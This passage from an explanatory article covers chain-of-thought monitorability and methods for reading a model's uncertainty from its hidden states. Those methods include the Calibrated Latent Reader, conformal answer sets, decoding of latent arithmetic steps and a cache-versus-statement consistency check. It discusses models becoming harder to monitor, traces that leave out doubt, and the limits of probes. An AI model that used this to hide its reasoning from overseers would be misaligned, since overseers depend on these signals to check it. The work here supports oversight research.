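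He also describes an experiment with a 1-billion-parameter model that feeds its last hidden state into the next step alongside the chosen token. The model wrote shorter traces on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after it learned to follow instructions.

His explanation of the cause is reasonable, but a shorter trace has less room to express doubt, whatever made it short. In the SELFDOUBT study, answers were right 96% of the time when their traces contained no hedges. An overseer can't assume that this figure holds for a new model that rarely hedges because it writes little.

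Recurrent depth also gives researchers who have the weights a new place to look for uncertainty. One 3.5-billion-parameter model that Raschka describes can stop looping when its next-token distribution barely changes between rounds. The distributions from earlier rounds never reach the text, but researchers could use them to see whether a token that was most likely at first became less likely later. However, a token may need many rounds because the calculation is harder, not because the model is uncertain. On a test of how everyday scenes continue, this model improved little after about eight rounds, while mathematics and programming benefited from more.

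### What lets a model do more without writing?

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies two stand-ins for monitorability: how well a model performs without a reasoning trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains, called controllability.

Performance without a reasoning trace improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity in the base model, meaning that the model predicted text better before further training. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

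These results partly support both sides of the argument about Astra. Better prediction is a general improvement unrelated to looping, which fits Raschka's view and Pachocki's statement that the decline doesn't depend on architectural changes. But some architectural changes also have an effect. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that lower perplexity reliably increases what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and that designs such as looping can add to the gain. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but doubts that it explains all of it. The post suggests that the training text may now contain many examples of companies monitoring traces.

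The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, has found the same trend as OpenAI. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

One of OpenAI's two measures, how well a model performs without writing a trace, is plausibly linked to uncertainty, though neither measure is about uncertainty itself. The more a model can work out before it writes, the more often it will have settled on an answer when the trace begins. DeepSeek-R1 already did this on many general-knowledge questions, where a probe could predict its answer from the start of the trace. The trace would then omit any doubt the model resolved before writing.

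Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model for writing traces that carry more information about its own output. The method needs neither labels nor a monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models they tested with deliberately degraded traces. In models with ordinary traces, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

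This kind of training could also make the model appear more confident. In the earlier example with two routes, the trace accounted for 0.65 of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the answer. If training raised this to 0.90 bits without changing the total, only 0.07 bits would remain after the trace. The trace would predict the model's answer better, but the answer-token probability would be even closer to 1 on every run.

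### The Calibrated Latent Reader

When a model reasons in continuous steps rather than words, an overseer needs another way to inspect its reasoning. In *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a small transformer for this purpose, the Calibrated Latent Reader. They tested it on two models trained with CODI, one based on GPT-2 and the other on a 1-billion-parameter Llama. Both models take six continuous steps before answering a grade-school arithmetic problem.

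The reader receives the hidden states of the steps so far, a question in words and the possible answers. It doesn't receive the arithmetic problem, so it can't solve the problem itself, and it doesn't receive any later states. It answers four questions:

- If the model continues from here, how likely is it to reach a right answer?
- If the model had to answer now, would it be right?
- Which of four options will the model give as its final answer?
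- Does a given number appear in the reference solution?

The reader gives each option j a score ℓⱼ, based on the hidden states, the question and that option alone. It then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(ℓⱼ) / Σ exp(ℓᵦ)

When the researchers let the options influence one another instead of scoring them separately, the reader's accuracy on the final answer fell by 1.0 percentage point with GPT-2 and 8.1 points with Llama.

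The first question needs special training data, because a CODI model that always writes its most likely answer gives the same answer on every run. The researchers therefore added noise to each later step:

z̃ = z + σ(‖z‖/√d)ε

Here z is the hidden state, ‖z‖ its length, d its number of dimensions, and ε a vector of random draws. The researchers ran each test problem 16 times from each step and used the share of correct answers as the target.

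With σ = 1.5, the noise lowered the GPT-2 model's accuracy from 42.3% to 37.4%, and only about a third of its states led to a mixture of right and wrong answers. With σ = 2, about 15% of the Llama model's states did. As in You and colleagues' experiments, the target therefore depends on how much noise the researchers chose to add. The second question avoids this problem, because the researchers can stop the model and check its answer.

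The table shows results for the GPT-2 model, averaged over the steps.

| Reader | Would an answer now be right? (AUROC) | Final answer, four options | Number in the solution, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden states | 0.51 | 35.9% | 49.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.84 | 53.4% | 50.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.85 | 65.4% | 72.0% |
| 1.7-billion-parameter language model | Not tested | 76.8% | 76.3% |
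| Calibrated Latent Reader | 0.83 | 76.1% | 76.2% |

The reader identified the model's final answer 76.1% of the time with the hidden states and 35.9% of the time without them. The second score is above the 25% expected from guessing because the options contain a little information about the answer. The larger language model did about as well as the reader with hidden states but used 648 times as much computation for this question. With the Llama model, the reader identified the final answer 72.1% of the time and had an AUROC of 0.82 on early answers.

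The reader is better at recovering content, such as which answer is coming. But on GPT-2, a linear probe did just as well at predicting whether an early answer is right, which is the question closest to uncertainty. Correctness seems easy to read from these states, even though the model writes nothing about it.

### From scores to answer sets

A reader's probabilities can be as badly calibrated as a model's. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore use conformal calibration, a statistical method that turns scores into a set of answers with a guaranteed chance of including the true answer. For the question about the final answer, the true answer is the one the model goes on to give.

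They set aside 500 problems and used half of them to rescale the reader's probabilities. On each of the other 250, they computed

s = 1 − p(true answer)

A high s means that the reader gave the true answer a low probability. They sorted these values and chose a threshold that nearly all of them fall below. For a 90% guarantee with 250 problems, it is the value at position

⌈(250 + 1) × 0.9⌉ = 226

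On a new problem, the set contains every answer whose value of 1 − p is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. A reader that assigns 0.55 to "40", 0.35 to "70" and the remaining 0.10 to two other options would return the set {40, 70}. If it assigned a probability of 0.92 to "40", the set would contain only "40".

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new problem could just as well have been one of the calibration problems. Its value of s is then equally likely to take any of the 251 places in the sorted list, so the chance that it falls in the first 226 is at least 226/251, or just over 90%. The researchers set a separate threshold for each type of question and each reasoning step.

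For the GPT-2 model's final answers, the sets contained the true answer 91.6% of the time and had 1.49 members on average. Sets built from a simpler neural probe contained it 92.0% of the time but averaged 2.16 members, so they were less informative.

A small set such as {70} means that the GPT-2 model will probably answer 70. That answer is still more likely to be wrong than right, because the model gets only 42% of the test problems right. The size of the set also reflects the reader's uncertainty, not the model's. A deterministic model's final answer is fixed from the first step, so a larger set only means that the reader can't tell which answer it will be.

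The 90% is also an average, so coverage could be 99% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones. In the tests, the model's final answer was always one of the four options. An overseer who had to guess the options could leave out that answer, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

The guarantee also no longer holds when conditions change, because the new problems are not exchangeable with the calibration problems. Measured coverage still stayed within five percentage points of 90% in all 32 tests with a different source model, different problems or later steps. But the new problems were also simple arithmetic word problems, so these results are little evidence of how the sets would perform on other kinds of questions, such as medical ones.

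### Problems and attempts

An AUROC of 0.83 can come almost entirely from differences in difficulty between problems, so it doesn't show that the reader can spot reasoning that has gone wrong. Suppose a model gets 80% of its attempts right on one problem and 20% on another. A reader that scores every attempt on the easy problem 0.8 and every attempt on the hard one 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.80, although it can't tell right attempts from wrong ones on the same problem.

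Wang, Zhou and colleagues write the chance of success from state z on problem x as

V(z) = μ(x) + ν(z)

where μ(x) is the average for the problem and ν(z) is how much better or worse this attempt is. To rank attempts at one problem, a reader has to detect ν. The readers they tested barely did. Across problems, their AUROC was 0.82 to 0.86, but within a problem the correlation between their scores and the actual chances of success was only about 0.1.

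This made the scores useless for choosing among attempts. With 16 noisy continuations per problem, at least one was right for 53.3% of problems. The researchers tried 90 ways of using readers to pick a continuation, and the best scored 0.9 points below the model's 42.3% in a single run without noise. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of a gain.

Xi and colleagues found a milder version of this weakness in probes on models that reason in text. Either kind of reader can help an overseer decide which problems to send to a person, but neither reliably shows whether a particular piece of reasoning contains a mistake.

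### Turning hidden steps into words

The Calibrated Latent Reader answers only questions it was trained on. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried to recover the reasoning itself. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The models rarely needed their continuous steps on logic puzzles, as other researchers had found, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for reasoning only in arithmetic.

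They converted each continuous step into next-token probabilities and listed the ten most likely words. Then they searched the lists for a known correct solution, working backwards from the answer. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus, and the model has to find her total time. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model, the most likely word was "30" at one step, "40" at a later step and "70" at the last.

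Researchers found a complete correct solution in up to 65 to 93% of the problems the model answered correctly, depending on the model. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since there are ten words to choose from at each step and the problems use small numbers.

A second method doesn't require knowing the solution and gives stronger evidence. It involves guessing a calculation that a step might contain, changing the prompt, and checking whether the decoded words change as they should. For example, if Carmen solves 4 crosswords instead of 3, "30" should become "40". With this method, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a line of reasoning for most of the right answers but only a minority of the wrong ones.

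Failure to find a verifiable line of reasoning is therefore a warning sign that requires no training on graded answers. The sign is rough, because the model may have solved the problem in a way the search didn't consider.

Decoded steps reveal less about how unsure the model was. In the Carmen problem, the most probable alternatives to "70" at the final answer were "90" and "110". These might be answers the model nearly gave, or just other round numbers. The method is also less informative when a model spreads its probability over many words. In three of the four models, ten words typically covered at least 90% of the probability, but in the Llama version of CODI it took about 5,000.

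### Readable text or a trained reader?

Written reasoning can reveal doubts that nobody thought to ask about. If a model writes that it is unsure whether 2024 was a leap year, an overseer knows what to check. A probe that reads the model's hidden states might give the same answer a 60% chance of being right without showing that the doubt is about the leap year. Reading the text also requires no access to the weights and no graded answers, although most users of closed models see only a summary of the reasoning.

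A model's written reasoning is a less dependable sign of its uncertainty than its hidden states are. Models often write "wait" after their answer has settled, and they can leave out doubts. Probes of hidden states don't require the model to put its uncertainty into words, and they have usually predicted errors better than stated confidence does.

But those probes were trained on graded answers. An overseer most needs a measure of confidence on questions that nobody can grade yet. There, a probe has to apply what it learned from easier questions, and no conformal guarantee covers that step. A probe for a new model also needs training data from that model, though not always much. Wang, Zhou and colleagues adapted a reader from one CODI model to the other with 100 to 300 labels, and it did better than probes trained from scratch.

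Researchers can also train probes on models that reason in text, so an overseer with access to the hidden states can use both the probes and the text. Such an overseer gains little from replacing the text with continuous states, unless those states carry more information about the model's uncertainty than the hidden states behind written reasoning. There is little evidence that they do. In most tests on pretrained models, continuous steps either followed one option or hardly affected the answer.

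A model's key-value cache can also be compared with what the model writes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this on two copies of Qwen3-4B, one of which passed its cache to the other and also made a public statement. Their system extracted facts from the cache and raised an alarm when they didn't fit the statement. In these artificial cases, it detected 93.1% of the caches in which the researchers had swapped a fact, with false alarms on about 5% of the unaltered ones. A simpler attention probe detected 97.9%.

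A similar check could flag answers for which a model states 90% confidence while a reader estimates 50%. It would be harder to validate because nobody has an independent record of how unsure a model is, whereas the researchers knew exactly which facts they had put into each message.
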